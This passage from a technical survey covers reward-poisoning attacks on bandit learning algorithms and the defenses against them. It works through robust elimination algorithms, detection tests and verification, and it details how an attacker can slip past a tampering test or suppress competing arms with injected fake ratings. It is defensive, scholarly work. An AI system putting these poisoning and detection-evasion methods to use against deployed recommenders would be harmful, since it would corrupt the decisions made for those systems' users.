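The analysis by Lykouris and colleagues had C/Δ_a for each arm instead of C. (The lemma behind the new bound states 6C/Δ, while its proof uses 8C/Δ. The smaller figure is also correct, because the attacker has only one budget for the two arms that the learner compares.)

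A bound that doesn't depend on the gap can still be useless when the gap is small and the horizon short. On the news site with click rates of 5% and 3%, the same calculation gives about 182,000 pulls of each article with ordinary intervals and 354,000 with C = 1,000. The site's clean regret rises from about 3,600 clicks to 7,100. Alternating between the articles for all of its million visitors would lose only 10,000, and the site would do that with an assumed budget of 2,000. Intervals that accounted for how rare clicks are would be narrower, but the C/N term would stay the same.

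### Why the loss grows with the number of arms

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order KC, where K is the number of arms and C is the attacker's budget. To see why, suppose there are 20 environments with 20 arms each. In each environment, a different arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others always give 0. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 changes every 0.5 to 0, which makes the good arm look like the others for its first 2,000 pulls.

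Until the budget runs out, the learner receives only zeros, so it makes the same choices in all 20 environments. In the first 20,000 rounds, it pulls at least ten arms no more than 2,000 times each. If the good arm is one of them, the learner has pulled other arms in at least 18,000 rounds and lost at least 9,000 in reward. For K arms, the same argument gives a loss of about C(K/2 − 1).

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* contains an earlier version of this argument for linear bandits. With two or three arms, the counting argument gives a lower bound of zero, but the lower bound by Gupta and colleagues still makes a loss of order C unavoidable. The best algorithms lose only order C to an adversary that must corrupt rewards before seeing the learner's choice, so an attacker that sees the choice first can do about K times as much damage with the same budget.

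### Attacks larger than the assumed budget

The designer has to choose C before knowing who will attack. The table repeats the two-armed calculation for four values of C, with click rates of 75% and 25% and a million rounds. The last column gives the smallest total change to the rewards that makes the learner drop the good arm.

| Assumed budget C | Regret without an attack | Regret when the attacker uses all of C | Change needed to remove the good arm |
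|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 146 | 110 |
| 100 | 460 | 590 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 2,620 | 3,740 | 3,630 |
| 10,000 | 21,800 | 32,200 | 31,900 |

An attacker needs more than three times the assumed budget to make the learner fail, because the tampering has to overcome the learner's allowances for tampering and noise as well as the real gap between the arms. With C = 1,000, an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of 3,630 gets the good arm dropped after 2,420 pulls. An elimination algorithm never returns to a dropped arm, so the attacker can then stop, and the learner's regret still rises from under 4,000 to almost 499,000.

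Guarding against a larger budget also increases the learner's regret on every run, even when nobody attacks. Raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the clean regret by about eight.

### When the learner doesn't know the budget

Wang and colleagues also propose PE-WR, which needs no estimate of the budget. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase it collects fresh data on the remaining arms and drops arms by a rule like SE-WR's, using an assumed budget that falls over time. With two arms and a million rounds, the assumed budget is 707 for the first nine phases and 512 in the tenth, which lasts 1,024 rounds. It then halves in every phase until it reaches 1 in the final phase, which covers almost half of the rounds.

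The assumed budget can fall because mistakes in long phases are small. Suppose there are two arms and the attacker's real budget is C. The assumed budget drops below C in a phase with roughly T/(4C) pulls of each arm. From then on, the attacker may be able to get the best arm dropped, but cannot shift an average by more than about 4C²/T. The trick works only if the other arm is nearly as good, within order C²/T. Losing that much in each of T rounds adds up to order C². For K arms, the proven bound is

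√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithms.

In the example with a gap of 0.5, PE-WR without an attack drops the bad arm at the end of its twelfth phase, after 4,095 pulls and a regret of about 2,050. An attacker who waits for the eleventh phase, when the assumed budget is 256, can get the good arm dropped by changing the rewards by a total of about 1,200. Tampering in earlier phases would not help, because the learner uses only the current phase's data and its confidence intervals in those phases are too wide for it to drop either arm.

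The KC² term grows quickly with the budget. With two arms and a million rounds, a budget of 100 makes it 20,000, and a budget of 707 makes it a million, more than the learner could lose. If the designer guessed these budgets correctly, SE-WR's corresponding term, KC, is only 200 and 1,414.

This penalty is unavoidable for a learner with clean regret of order √T. By the two-worlds argument, an attack with a budget about equal to the clean regret forces linear regret. When the budget C is of order √T, the regret must therefore reach order T, which is C². A bound of √T + C^1.5 is impossible because it would limit regret to order T^0.75 at that budget.

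This argument applies to SE-WR even though the algorithm is given C. Protection against corruption raises its clean regret to order KC when C is large. PE-WR keeps its clean regret near √(KT) but isn't protected against larger attacks.

### What worse clean regret buys

The same argument applies to other rates. Wang and colleagues show that if a learner's regret is at most of order T^α + C^β for every budget C, where 1/2 ≤ α < 1, then β must be at least 1/α. Ignoring constants, this gives the following for a million rounds.

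| Clean regret | Smallest possible power of C | Budget at which regret can become linear |
|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2) = 1,000 | C² | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) = 10,000 | C^(3/2) | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) ≈ 31,600 | C^(4/3) | 31,600 |

A designer who accepts ten times the clean regret can hope to withstand ten times the attack budget. The simplest way is to run SE-WR with a larger assumed budget, such as T^(2/3)/K. For attacks within that budget, its regret is then at most of order T^(2/3), plus the usual (log T)/Δ terms, but the regret is the same whether the attack is large or absent.

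MS-SE-WR, another algorithm by Wang and colleagues, is designed to make the loss depend on the actual attack. It sets up about log₂ T copies of a variant of SE-WR, or 20 for a million rounds, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master algorithm then learns from the rewards which copy to use. If the master is Exp3.P, a relative of Exp3, the expected regret is of order √(KC) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For a fixed number of arms, this stays sublinear for budgets up to nearly T^(2/3), while PE-WR's bound becomes useless at much smaller budgets. PE-WR has the better bound for budgets below about T^(4/9), or 460 in a million rounds.

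The proof of this bound is less convincing than the others. It inserts the copies' guarantee into an existing theorem on choosing among stochastic bandit algorithms, but does not separately address the false rewards that the master receives. The attacker alters both the data the copies learn from and the data the master uses to judge them.

Wang and colleagues simulated ten arms with click rates from 45% to 90% over 200,000 rounds. The attacker used Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, with budgets of 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. Among the learners that knew the budget, SE-WR had sublinear regret at every budget tested, while earlier algorithms did badly under attack. Among those that didn't know it, only MS-SE-WR still had sublinear regret at 9,000.

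The theory doesn't explain that last result, because at budgets of 3,000 and above the bounds for PE-WR and MS-SE-WR are far larger than 90,000, the most any learner could lose in this simulation. The attack may have been poorly suited to these algorithms, since Jun and colleagues designed it for a learner that ranks arms by average reward plus a bonus. An attacker who knew the elimination rule would probably do better.

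### Arms that share features

A loss of order KC is discouraging for a site with 10,000 articles. If d numbers describe each article and the click rate is a weighted sum of them, the learner only has to estimate d weights, which it can do by testing a small selection of articles.

Robust phased elimination, the algorithm in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, uses this structure. In each phase it chooses a small set of arms, of order d log log d, whose rewards together give a good estimate for every remaining arm. It pulls each arm in the set a minimum number of times, so that the attacker can't distort the estimate through an arm with very few pulls. Then it fits the weights and drops arms by a widened threshold. For k arms and a known budget, the regret is of order

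√(dT log(k/δ)) + d^(3/2) · C log T,

up to very small factors. With 10,000 articles and d = 10, the factor in front of C is about 32 times a logarithm, instead of 10,000. When the learner doesn't know the budget, it uses a falling assumed budget, as PE-WR later did, and the bound gains a C² term.

Bogunovic and colleagues simulated the version of the robust algorithm for an unknown budget with 50 arms, d = 5, 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. Averaged over ten runs, it ended with about the same regret as LinUCB and Thompson sampling. But in the worst two runs, which matter to an operator who runs the system only once, LinUCB and Thompson sampling had linear regret, while the robust algorithm's regret levelled off.

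Robust phased elimination has to pull the same arm many times, which is impossible if the options change with every visitor. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solve this with weighted regression. The learner estimates the weights by least squares, but it gives each observation an importance of

w = min( 1, α/u ),

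where u measures how uncertain the learner was about the chosen option at the time and α is a threshold. In ordinary least squares, a single false reward does the most damage when the learner has little other data on similar options. The formula reduces the influence of exactly those observations.

With α = 0.1 and a starting uncertainty of 1, the first reward from an option that shares no features with the others gets a weight of 0.1, and its rewards reach a weight of 1 only after about 180 pulls. In general, changing a reward by 1 can shift the estimate by at most α, on the scale that the confidence intervals use, so a total change of C can shift it by at most αC. Setting α near √d/C keeps this shift about as large as the ordinary noise, so the learner doesn't need much wider intervals.

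With a known budget C, the regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, and both terms match lower bounds. Earlier methods without this weighting had a term of order dC√T. For d = 10, C = 100 and a million rounds, dC is 1,000 and dC√T is a million. When the budget is unknown, He and colleagues run the algorithm with an assumed budget of √T. The regret is then of order d√T for attacks up to that size and linear in T for larger ones. SE-WR has the same sharp break.

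*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of phased elimination that draws arms at random to reach a term of order dC for a fixed set of arms. With a smaller allowance, the same algorithm also achieves the optimal √d · C against the corrupting adversary, and the paper proves that no deterministic learner can do this. All these results assume that extreme rewards are rare. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) addresses the case where they are common.

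There is one setting in which a learner gets robustness without paying for it. If the options on offer vary enough from round to round, a greedy learner that always picks the best-looking one has regret of order

(1/λ₀) · (√(dT log(dT/δ)) + C log T),

apart from small terms, as *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows. Here λ₀ measures how varied the options are. The learner doesn't need to know C, and its loss grows in proportion to C instead of C². This is possible because the attacker can't cut off the supply of true data. In the two-worlds argument the learner stops pulling the good arm, whereas here its ordinary choices keep revealing every weight. When λ₀ is close to zero, the bound becomes useless.

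In an experiment with film ratings, the learner chose among 30 randomly drawn films in each of 20,000 rounds. Greedy, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with a budget of 150. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might have succeeded.

### Learners that must also be fair

Zhang and Wang prove that their fair learner's regret, which is of order log²T + C when the budget is known, is the best that any fair learner can guarantee. Without the fairness condition, regret of order log T is possible in their linear setting. The extra factor of log T comes from choosing at random while the ranking of the arms is unclear.

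The C term applies even without an attack, because the learner still runs the extra exploration rounds. The constant is large. With ten arms and ten visitor characteristics, the theorem requires at least 64,000 random rounds per unit of budget. In the simulation with a budget of 200, the robust learner had much lower regret and made fewer unfair choices than the others. But the simulation lasted only 10,000 rounds, so it can't have used the theorem's constant.

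Zhang and Wang also drop the assumption that rewards are weighted sums and require only that similar visitors have similar expected rewards. The learner then has to estimate each arm's reward separately for every small group of visitors, and the attacker can concentrate on a few groups. With ten characteristics and moderately smooth rewards, the loss due to corruption can be of order C^(1/3) · T^(2/3). By this formula, a budget of 1,000 over a million rounds gives a loss of 100,000, compared with 1,000 in the linear case, so more flexible models can be much easier to poison.

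### Settling for most of the reward

Zuo aims for a competitive ratio close to 1 instead of sublinear regret. A learner has a competitive ratio of 1 − ε if its total reward is at least 1 − ε times the total reward the best arm would have given, minus o(T). The learner doesn't need to know the attacker's budget, as long as that budget is o(T).

The simpler of Zuo's two algorithms is epsilon-greedy with a fixed exploration rate. It pulls each arm with probability ε/K, except the arm with the highest average reward, which gets the remaining probability. Because it keeps receiving true rewards from every arm, it eventually recovers.

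In the earlier example, the two arms have click rates of 75% and 25%. With ε = 0.05, the worse-looking arm gets 2.5% of the pulls. An attacker with a budget of 1,000 can hide the gap of 0.5 for about 2,000 pulls of the good arm, which take 80,000 rounds. The table compares this algorithm's approximate regret over a million rounds with that of SE-WR, assuming a budget of 1,000.

| Total change to the rewards | SE-WR with C = 1,000 | Zuo's learner with ε = 0.05 |
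|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,620 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,740 | 50,500 |
| 3,630 | 499,000 | 150,000 |

Zuo's learner does worse than SE-WR on clean data and against the attack SE-WR is designed for. Against the larger attack, it loses less than a third as much as SE-WR, because it returns to the good arm after about 290,000 rounds and SE-WR never does. To be able to recover, Zuo's learner has to show the bad arm in one round out of 40, even if nobody ever attacks.

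A ratio of 1 − ε is also guaranteed only in the long run. With a change of 1,000, the learner in the table collects about 93% of the best possible reward over a million rounds, not 95%. And if the target's click rate is within 5% of the best arm's, an attacker can get the target displayed in every round without violating the guarantee.

The other algorithm, quantal response, pulls arm a with probability proportional to exp(λ · m_a/m_best), where m_a is the arm's average reward and m_best is the highest average, so the worse an arm looks, the less often the learner pulls it. Zuo gives two different values for λ. The value in the algorithm's description, 2 ln(K/ε), can be too small. With ten arms, ε = 0.05 and nine of the arms about 9% worse than the best, the learner loses about 7% of the reward even when all its averages are correct. The value in the proof, 2K/ε, is large enough, but with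 two arms and the same ε it equals 80. If the attacker pushes an arm's average to zero, the learner then pulls that arm with probability e^(−80). The learner would eventually recover, as the theorem says, but not within any practical horizon.

Zuo's simulations used two arms with click rates of 50% and 20%, 100,000 rounds, and an attacker who erased up to 1,000 clicks on the better arm. With both algorithms, more exploration sped up recovery but lowered the reward afterwards. The designer can make ε as small as desired, but not zero. Zuo proves that for every algorithm, some attack with a budget of o(T) keeps the competitive ratio below 1 by a fixed amount.

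## Cases in which the attack fails or is caught

In the two-worlds argument, the learner treats the arms as unrelated, trusts every reward and has no other source of data. Changing any of these assumptions can help. A learner that knows how the arms are related can use true rewards from one arm to correct false rewards from another. If it knows how much true rewards vary, it can test for tampering. If it can compare some rewards with a trusted source, the attacker no longer controls all of the learner's data.

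### Arms that share weights

In a linear bandit, every arm's mean reward depends on the same unknown weights, so a reward from one arm is also evidence about the others. Wang, Xu and Wang showed that this can stop an attacker from promoting some target arms when the total change to the rewards over T rounds is limited to o(T).

The example has three arms, which are articles on the news site. The site describes each article by its political slant and how much local news it contains.

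| Article | Slant | Local news | True click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (target) | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1% |

Both weights are one percentage point, so the click rate, in percent, is the sum of the two numbers. The site isn't given the weights and has to learn them.

A successful attack would make the site show article 1 almost all the time. But article 1 has a true click rate of 1% and no slant, so the site soon learns from its clicks that a unit of local news adds one percentage point. The attacker can still distort the weight on slant, but making readers seem to dislike one slant makes them seem to like the other. If the site estimates that weight as s, it expects click rates of (2 + s)% for article 2 and (2 − s)% for article 3. These add up to 4%, so at least one is 2% or more, and the site prefers that article to article 1. The attack can succeed only if the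 attacker falsifies article 1's own clicks in nearly every round, so the total falsification grows in proportion to T.

Without article 3, the attack works. The attacker pretends that the weight on slant is −2, and article 2 appears to get no clicks.

In general, the attacker needs a false set of weights, within the same size limit as the true ones, that gives the target its true mean reward and makes it better than every other arm by some margin ε. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that an attacker can promote the target at o(T) cost if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. Standard optimisation software can check this condition. If it holds, the attacker generates the other arms' rewards from the false weights, and every no-regret learner learns to choose the target. If it doesn't, LinUCB withstands every o(T)-cost attack on behalf of that target, even though it wasn't designed to be robust.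 Premise 3 fails in this case because no environment in the learner's class keeps the target's true rewards and also makes it better than every other arm.

Apart from the size limit, promotion is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the other arms is a multiple of the target and has at least as high an expected reward. The average of articles 2 and 3, for example, is (0, 2), which is twice the target and has an expected reward of 2%. The target's true rewards determine the expected reward of that average, so false weights can't lower it. If the arms are linearly independent, no such average exists, so an attacker can promote any of them.

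However, the theorem only rules out promoting a particular target, here article 1, so the site is still not immune. The attacker can promote article 3 instead by imitating weights of −0.5 for slant and 0.25 for local news. The three articles then appear to have click rates of 0.25%, 0% and 1%. Article 3 keeps its true rate and looks best, so the attack succeeds with o(T) total change to the rewards. The site loses two clicks per hundred visitors, the same as if it had shown article 1.

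Immunity requires that an attacker be unable to promote any inferior arm. This happens, for example, when a single nonzero number describes each arm, because the learner can then work out the only unknown weight from any arm's rewards. The protection also depends on the learner using these descriptions. Ordinary UCB treats the three articles as unrelated, so an attacker could make it show article 1.

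Wang, Xu and Wang's attack for unknown weights first falsifies all rewards so that the target looks best, which lets the attacker observe the target's true rewards. It then computes suitable false weights and switches to them. The total change to the rewards is of order T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against robust phased elimination, or about 32,000 and 63,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

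Against LinUCB, the attacker also has to correct the false data on the target from the first stage, and does so by changing a single reward enormously. With a million rounds, that change offsets about 1,000 earlier ones. The attacker can't make so large a change on a site that records clicks, because each reward is either a click or no click. Wang, Xu and Wang also acknowledge that a learner with a change detector might notice the switch between stages.

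### Choosing several items at once

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner picks a set of items, such as a list of articles for a site visitor, and sees the outcome of each item it tries. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a similar condition for these problems.

The attacker leaves the items in the target set alone and replaces the outcome of every other item with the worst possible value. If the target set then looks better than every other set, the attack works. If another set still looks better, some low-regret learner can withstand every attack that changes the data only a little. If there is a tie, the result depends on how the learner breaks it. Another set can still look better because sets can share items, and the attacker can't make a set look worse through the items it shares with the target.

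Balasubramanian and colleagues also require that the attack's cost and minimum horizon grow at most polynomially with the number of items. A site with 100 articles can choose about 75 million sets of five. An attack that treated each set as a separate arm might have o(T) cost in theory but need far more visitors than the site will ever have.

Ranked lists have almost no protection against the attack. Any rival list has to swap at least one target article for an article that now appears to get no clicks, so it looks worse as long as readers sometimes click on the target articles. But the attack can fail on routes through a network. Suppose each link has a delay between 0 and 1, and the attacker's route includes three links with delays of 0.9 each, or 2.7 in total. If a detour joins the same two points with only two links, its total delay is at most 2, even after the attacker has raised both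 links to the maximum, so the learner will keep choosing the detour.

In experiments on a network of 1,892 nodes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the attack behaved as the condition predicts. When the target was a route chosen to be impossible to promote, the learner almost never picked it, and the attacker's total tampering with the data kept growing in proportion to time. When the target was a randomly chosen route, the learner picked it in a growing number of rounds while the total tampering levelled off.

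Hiding the mean rewards from the attacker helps little when arms are independent, but it can help a lot when the learner chooses combinations of items. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a problem in which the attacker would accept any of n pairs of items, but only one pair is good enough to beat a safe option with a fixed reward. An attacker who knows the means can promote that pair with little manipulation, while one who doesn't has to steer the learner from pair to pair to find it.

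To make the learner try one pair, the attacker must first make an item in each of the other pairs look bad, then undo that for the next pair. Each reversal takes about 1/ε times as many pulls as the one before, where ε is the small reward difference built into the problem. With ε = 0.1, the reversals take roughly 10 pulls, then 100, then 1,000, and the total grows exponentially with n. The problem is contrived, though. For ranked lists, the attacker can pick almost any list and run the basic attack without knowing the means.

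### Choices with later consequences

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear condition to reinforcement learning, where each choice affects the situation the learner faces next. The attacker wants to induce a whole pattern of behaviour. The false weights must make each target action better in the long run, but this need only hold in situations that the target behaviour reaches. With only one step, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits.

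They tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, including one in which the attacker wanted a robot to run backwards. They fitted linear models to the tasks and used the condition to label each model vulnerable or robust. For each task, they attacked 100 models with each label, for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker achieved the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the models labelled vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those labelled robust.

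These predictions are good, but the attacker still won in 7% to 12% of the cases labeled robust, which is the more dangerous kind of error for anyone relying on the label. The label also describes the fitted model, not the task. Because training is random, the same task could be labeled robust in one run and vulnerable in the next.

### Testing the rewards for tampering

When the arms are independent, a learner might instead try to detect an attack. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test based on the fact that an arm's uncorrupted rewards all come from the same distribution.

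After each pull, the learner computes an interval around the arm's average reward, extending β(n) on either side, the same width ACE uses. If no rewards are poisoned, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval across all arms and rounds contains its arm's true mean. So the learner raises an alarm when an arm's intervals have no point in common, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

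ACE can trigger this alarm almost immediately. In the earlier example, the two arms have means of 1 and 0, with σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the learner pulls the better arm first, the attacker has no estimate of the target's reward yet and leaves the first reward alone. If that reward is 1, the first interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.31. On the second pull of that arm, ACE subtracts roughly 1.6, lowering the average to about 0.2. The new interval ends below 0.5, so the two intervals don't overlap.

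To avoid an alarm, the attacker must keep the arm's long-run average no lower than r₁ − β(1), where r₁ is the first reward the learner received from it. If this is still above the target's mean, the attacker is stuck. Write D for the difference between r₁ and the target's mean. Wang, Wang and Wang prove that when D > β(1), an undetected attack of cost C makes UCB pull the target at most

max( 3C/(D − β(1)), 81σ² ln T/(D − β(1))², (π²K/(3δ))^(2/5) )

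times, with probability at least 1 − 1/T³. In the example, D is 1 and β(1) is about 0.31, so an attacker with a budget of 1,000 gets at most about 4,400 target pulls in a million rounds. An o(T) budget buys only o(T) pulls. They prove a similar result for epsilon-greedy.

If D < β(1), an attacker who knows the test can get past it. For the first arm, the attacker lowers the average exactly as far as the test allows, to r₁ − β(1) − β(n) after n pulls. For every other non-target arm, the attacker makes the first reward very low and then subtracts a constant from each later one, which doesn't change how much the rewards vary and so doesn't trigger the test. With a probability that the attacker can set close to 1, UCB then pulls the target in all but order log T rounds, and the attack cost is also of order log T.

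In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually caught Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB. Wang, Wang and Wang compared the two attacks at gaps of half β(1), β(1) and twice β(1), and the stealthy attack ran to the end without an alarm at all three.

They conclude that whether an undetected attack succeeds depends on the environment and on the first reward, which they regard as outside anyone's control. But the attacker can alter the first reward too. Subtracting a constant, which works on the other arms, would also work on the first arm, starting in round one. The only obstacle is that the attacker doesn't yet know how much to subtract. If mean rewards could be anything, no guess would be safe, but an attacker who roughly knows their size can subtract more than enough. The theorem still holds in that case, but its condition on r₁ is no longer met.

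No test of the rewards can reliably catch an attacker who behaves consistently from the start. In the version of World B with clicks, the learner's data have the same distribution as honest data in World A. So a test that raises a false alarm in World A at most 5% of the time also catches the attack in World B at most 5% of the time. The attacker doesn't need precise knowledge, since erasing any fixed share over one third of arm 2's clicks makes arm 2 look worse than arm 1.

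This test also works poorly on clicks. Rewards of 0 or 1 can have a σ of up to 1/2, and at that value β(1) is about 1.56 for two arms and δ = 0.05. This is larger than the range of possible rewards, so D can never exceed β(1).

The test is more useful against an attacker who arrives late. After n uncorrupted pulls of an arm, an attacker can't lower the arm's long-run average by more than about β(n) without raising an alarm. With σ = 0.1, this limit is 0.05 after 100 pulls. On the news site with click rates of 5% and 3%, the test needs about 32,000 uncorrupted displays of the better article before it can stop an attacker from hiding the difference. The test also needs an article's appeal to stay constant, since fading interest lowers the click rate much as an attack would.

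Wang, Wang and Wang leave open what the learner should do after an alarm. The learner could discard its estimates and start again, but the attacker would still be there and could now be consistent from the first round.

### Checking some rewards against a trusted source

In World B, the arms are independent and the attacker's data look genuine, so neither shared weights nor testing helps. A single true reward from arm 2 would expose the noiseless version of the attack. Rangi and colleagues study a learner that can spend resources to get such rewards. In any round, it may verify the reward by receiving the true one through a channel the attacker can't tamper with.

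The simplest method is explore-then-commit, in which the learner verifies every reward it receives while exploring. It commits once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T. Only the rewards after that point are unverified, and falsifying them doesn't change the learner's choices. The expected regret is of order Σ(log T)/Δ_a, the same as without an attack, and the expected number of verifications is of order Σ(log T)/Δ_a².

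The number of checks needed depends heavily on the gap. With two arms, a million rounds and the elimination rule from the previous section, the learner needs about 930 checks for a gap of 0.5 and 15,000 for the gap of 1/8 in World B. For click rates of 5% and 3%, it needs 580,000, more than half of all visitors. The rule does not account for the low variance of rare clicks. A comparison that did would need only about 5,300 checked displays of each article for the same confidence.

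With bad luck, exploration could last until the end of the horizon, so Rangi and colleagues also give a version of UCB that mixes verified exploration with exploitation. Its regret and number of checks are of the same order as before. They prove that order log T checks are necessary. If a learner that does well in every environment makes fewer checks than this, by a factor of even a small power of log T, some attack pushes its regret above order log T.

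*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) applies the idea to a team of learners that face the same arms. A learner recommends an arm to the others with a confidence interval computed only from verified rewards, and the others ignore recommendations whose intervals are too wide. The whole team settles on the best arm, however much the attacker falsifies, after a total of about K/Δ² checks, times a logarithm, where Δ is the smallest gap. Twenty learners therefore need hardly more checks than one. The result holds even if the attacker knows which rewards the learners will verify.

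The learner does worse when it can make at most B checks. If the attacker can falsify everything else, only the B true rewards carry any information, and Rangi and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order T·√(K/B). With two arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 141,000 for 100 checks and 14,000 for 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. A learner can't keep both regret and the number of checks small, because their sum is at least of order T^(2/3) in the worst case.

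With K arms and a fixed budget of B checks, there is always a gap in mean reward of around √(K/B) that is too small for the checks to detect but still adds up to regret over T rounds. This is consistent with the result that order log T checks are enough, because that result holds for a fixed gap, and the number of checks needed grows as the gap shrinks.

A limited number of checks helps more when the attacker's budget is also limited. Secure-BARBAR, a modified version of BARBAR, verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm and keeps their average rewards as reference points. If an arm's later average falls outside a permitted range around its reference point, the algorithm uses the nearest edge of that range instead. The loss then grows with the attacker's budget only up to order T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors and treating the number of arms as fixed.

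The proof covers only the corrupting adversary. Rangi and colleagues say that a similar method works against an attacker who sees the learner's choice, if the learner knows the attacker's budget. They leave the case of an unknown budget open.

All of these guarantees assume that a verified reward is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines a related problem without an attacker, in which a learner trains on the verdicts of an automatic checker that rewards some wrong answers. In simulated contextual bandits, the result depended on how common these wrongly rewarded answers were at the start. With an initial share of 10%, the learner's true accuracy rose along with its reward from the checker. With 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. The paper also tests audits as a way to correct the checker's errors.

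## Attackers who can only add fake records

On a site with star ratings, someone who wants to promote a product can usually only open accounts and post their own ratings, each between 1 and 5. The ratings from real customers stay in the data, whereas the attackers in most of the earlier sections could rewrite them.

An attacker who can only add fake records is limited more by being unable to rewrite true rewards than by the cap on reward size. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who overwrites them with zeros defeats every learner with regret of order log T. Rangi and colleagues put the total change needed against UCB at order (K − 1) log T/μ², where μ is the target arm's mean reward. A low μ increases the change needed, but the attack still works against every learner in this class. No such general argument applies to an attacker who can only add records, because the true rewards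 from every arm remain in the data.

### Rewriting a stored log

The older baseline is Liu and Shroff's offline attack on a stored log, in which the attacker knows the algorithm and can change any reward by any amount. Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker minimises the sum of the squared changes while making the target's average exceed every other arm's by a small margin. Against UCB, the target's index must exceed the others in the same way. The exact condition for Thompson sampling involves an integral that is hard to work with, so Liu and Shroff use a simpler condition that guarantees the exact one is met. The attack may therefore change the rewards more than necessary.

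Suppose a log with two arms holds 998 rewards averaging 1 from the best arm and two rewards averaging 0 from the target. Liu and Shroff measure an attack's effort as the root of the summed squares of the changes, divided by the same quantity for the original rewards. Lowering the best arm's average by y adds 998y² to the sum of squared changes, while raising the target's by x adds only 2x². The attack that takes the least effort therefore leaves the best arm almost untouched and raises the target's two rewards by nearly 1 each. Its effort is √2/√998, or about 4.5%.

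This is consistent with the simulation, in which the ratio stayed below 10% for all three algorithms. The target arm's mean was 0, and the other arms' means were random values between 0 and 1. UCB needed the smallest changes, probably because a rarely pulled target already has a large bonus.

Every trial succeeded, but this was close to guaranteed because the optimisation problem always has a solution, and Liu and Shroff counted a trial as a success if the altered data met the condition. The effect may also be short-lived. In the example, a single true reward of 0 from the target arm lowers its average from 1 to 0.67, and the learner returns to the best arm at the next update, which comes within a day on a site that updates nightly.

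(A newer offline attack, by Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-Dimensional Offline Bandits*, leaves the data alone and alters the model that scores the options.)

### Fake records in a running system

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, study an attacker who adds fake records while the learner is running. The attacker can add records for any arm, including arms the learner hasn't chosen, with any reward in the permitted range. The learner can't tell fake records from real ones, so after each one it updates the arm's average reward, adds 1 to the arm's pull count and moves on to the next round. The attack succeeds if the learner genuinely pulls the target arm T − o(T) times while both the number of fake records and their total distance from the arms' true means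 are o(T).

Against UCB, a bad fake rating does two things. It lowers the arm's average, and it shrinks the arm's exploration bonus, because the learner thinks it has more data. The bonus is 3σ√(ln t / N), where N counts true and fake records together. It stays below 3σδ₀, for a margin δ₀ that the attacker picks, until round

e^(Nδ₀²).

A cautious estimate of the target's mean is its average minus 2β(N_target), where β is ACE's confidence width. If the arm's average is already 3σδ₀ below this estimate, then with high probability UCB does not pull the arm until that round. For δ₀ = 0.2, the suppression lasts as follows.

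| Records on the arm, N | UCB ignores the arm until about round |
|---|---|
| 100 | 55 |
| 200 | 3,000 |
| 300 | 163,000 |
| 346 | 1,020,000 |

Every additional 100 fake records multiply the round number at which UCB returns to the arm by 55. The logarithm in UCB's bonus keeps regret low when there is no attack, but it also makes UCB very slow to return to an arm with many bad records.

The one-time attack follows directly. The attacker waits until a competing arm has ln T/δ₀² records, which is 346 for a million rounds, and then adds enough ratings at the lowest permitted value r_min to bring its average down to the required level ℓ. If the average is m, this takes

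N · (m − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min)

fake records. With m = 0.8, ℓ = 0.2 and r_min = 0, the attacker adds three fake zeros for every existing record, or 1,038 in all. UCB then ignores the arm for the rest of the million rounds. The number of fake records per arm is of order log T, and so is their total distance from the true mean.

### How low the fake ratings must go

The attack needs room below the target. If the target's own average is near the bottom of the scale, no legal rating can make a competitor look clearly worse. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that

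r_min ≤ μ_target − 3β(1) − 3σδ₀.

This assumption is much too strong for the intended systems. In the main experiment, K is 10, σ is 0.5 and the error probability is 0.05, which makes 3β(1) about 5.4. The target's mean would have to be at least that far above the lowest reward, but rewards only run from 0 to 1, so the theorems as printed don't cover clicks. Star ratings have the same problem unless they are unusually consistent, because a wider scale usually comes with more noise.

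They also give a weaker condition, the one that matters in practice. It has to hold only in the round when the attacker injects data, and it replaces 3β(1) with 2β(N_target), which shrinks as the learner collects data on the target. With their settings and a target average of 0.5, the learner must have about 1,000 records on the target before the attacker can act. A target that averages less than 0.3 can't be promoted with δ₀ = 0.2, however long the attacker waits. A smaller δ₀ lowers the 0.3 threshold, but the number of records needed on each competitor grows as 1/δ₀².

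### Spreading the records out

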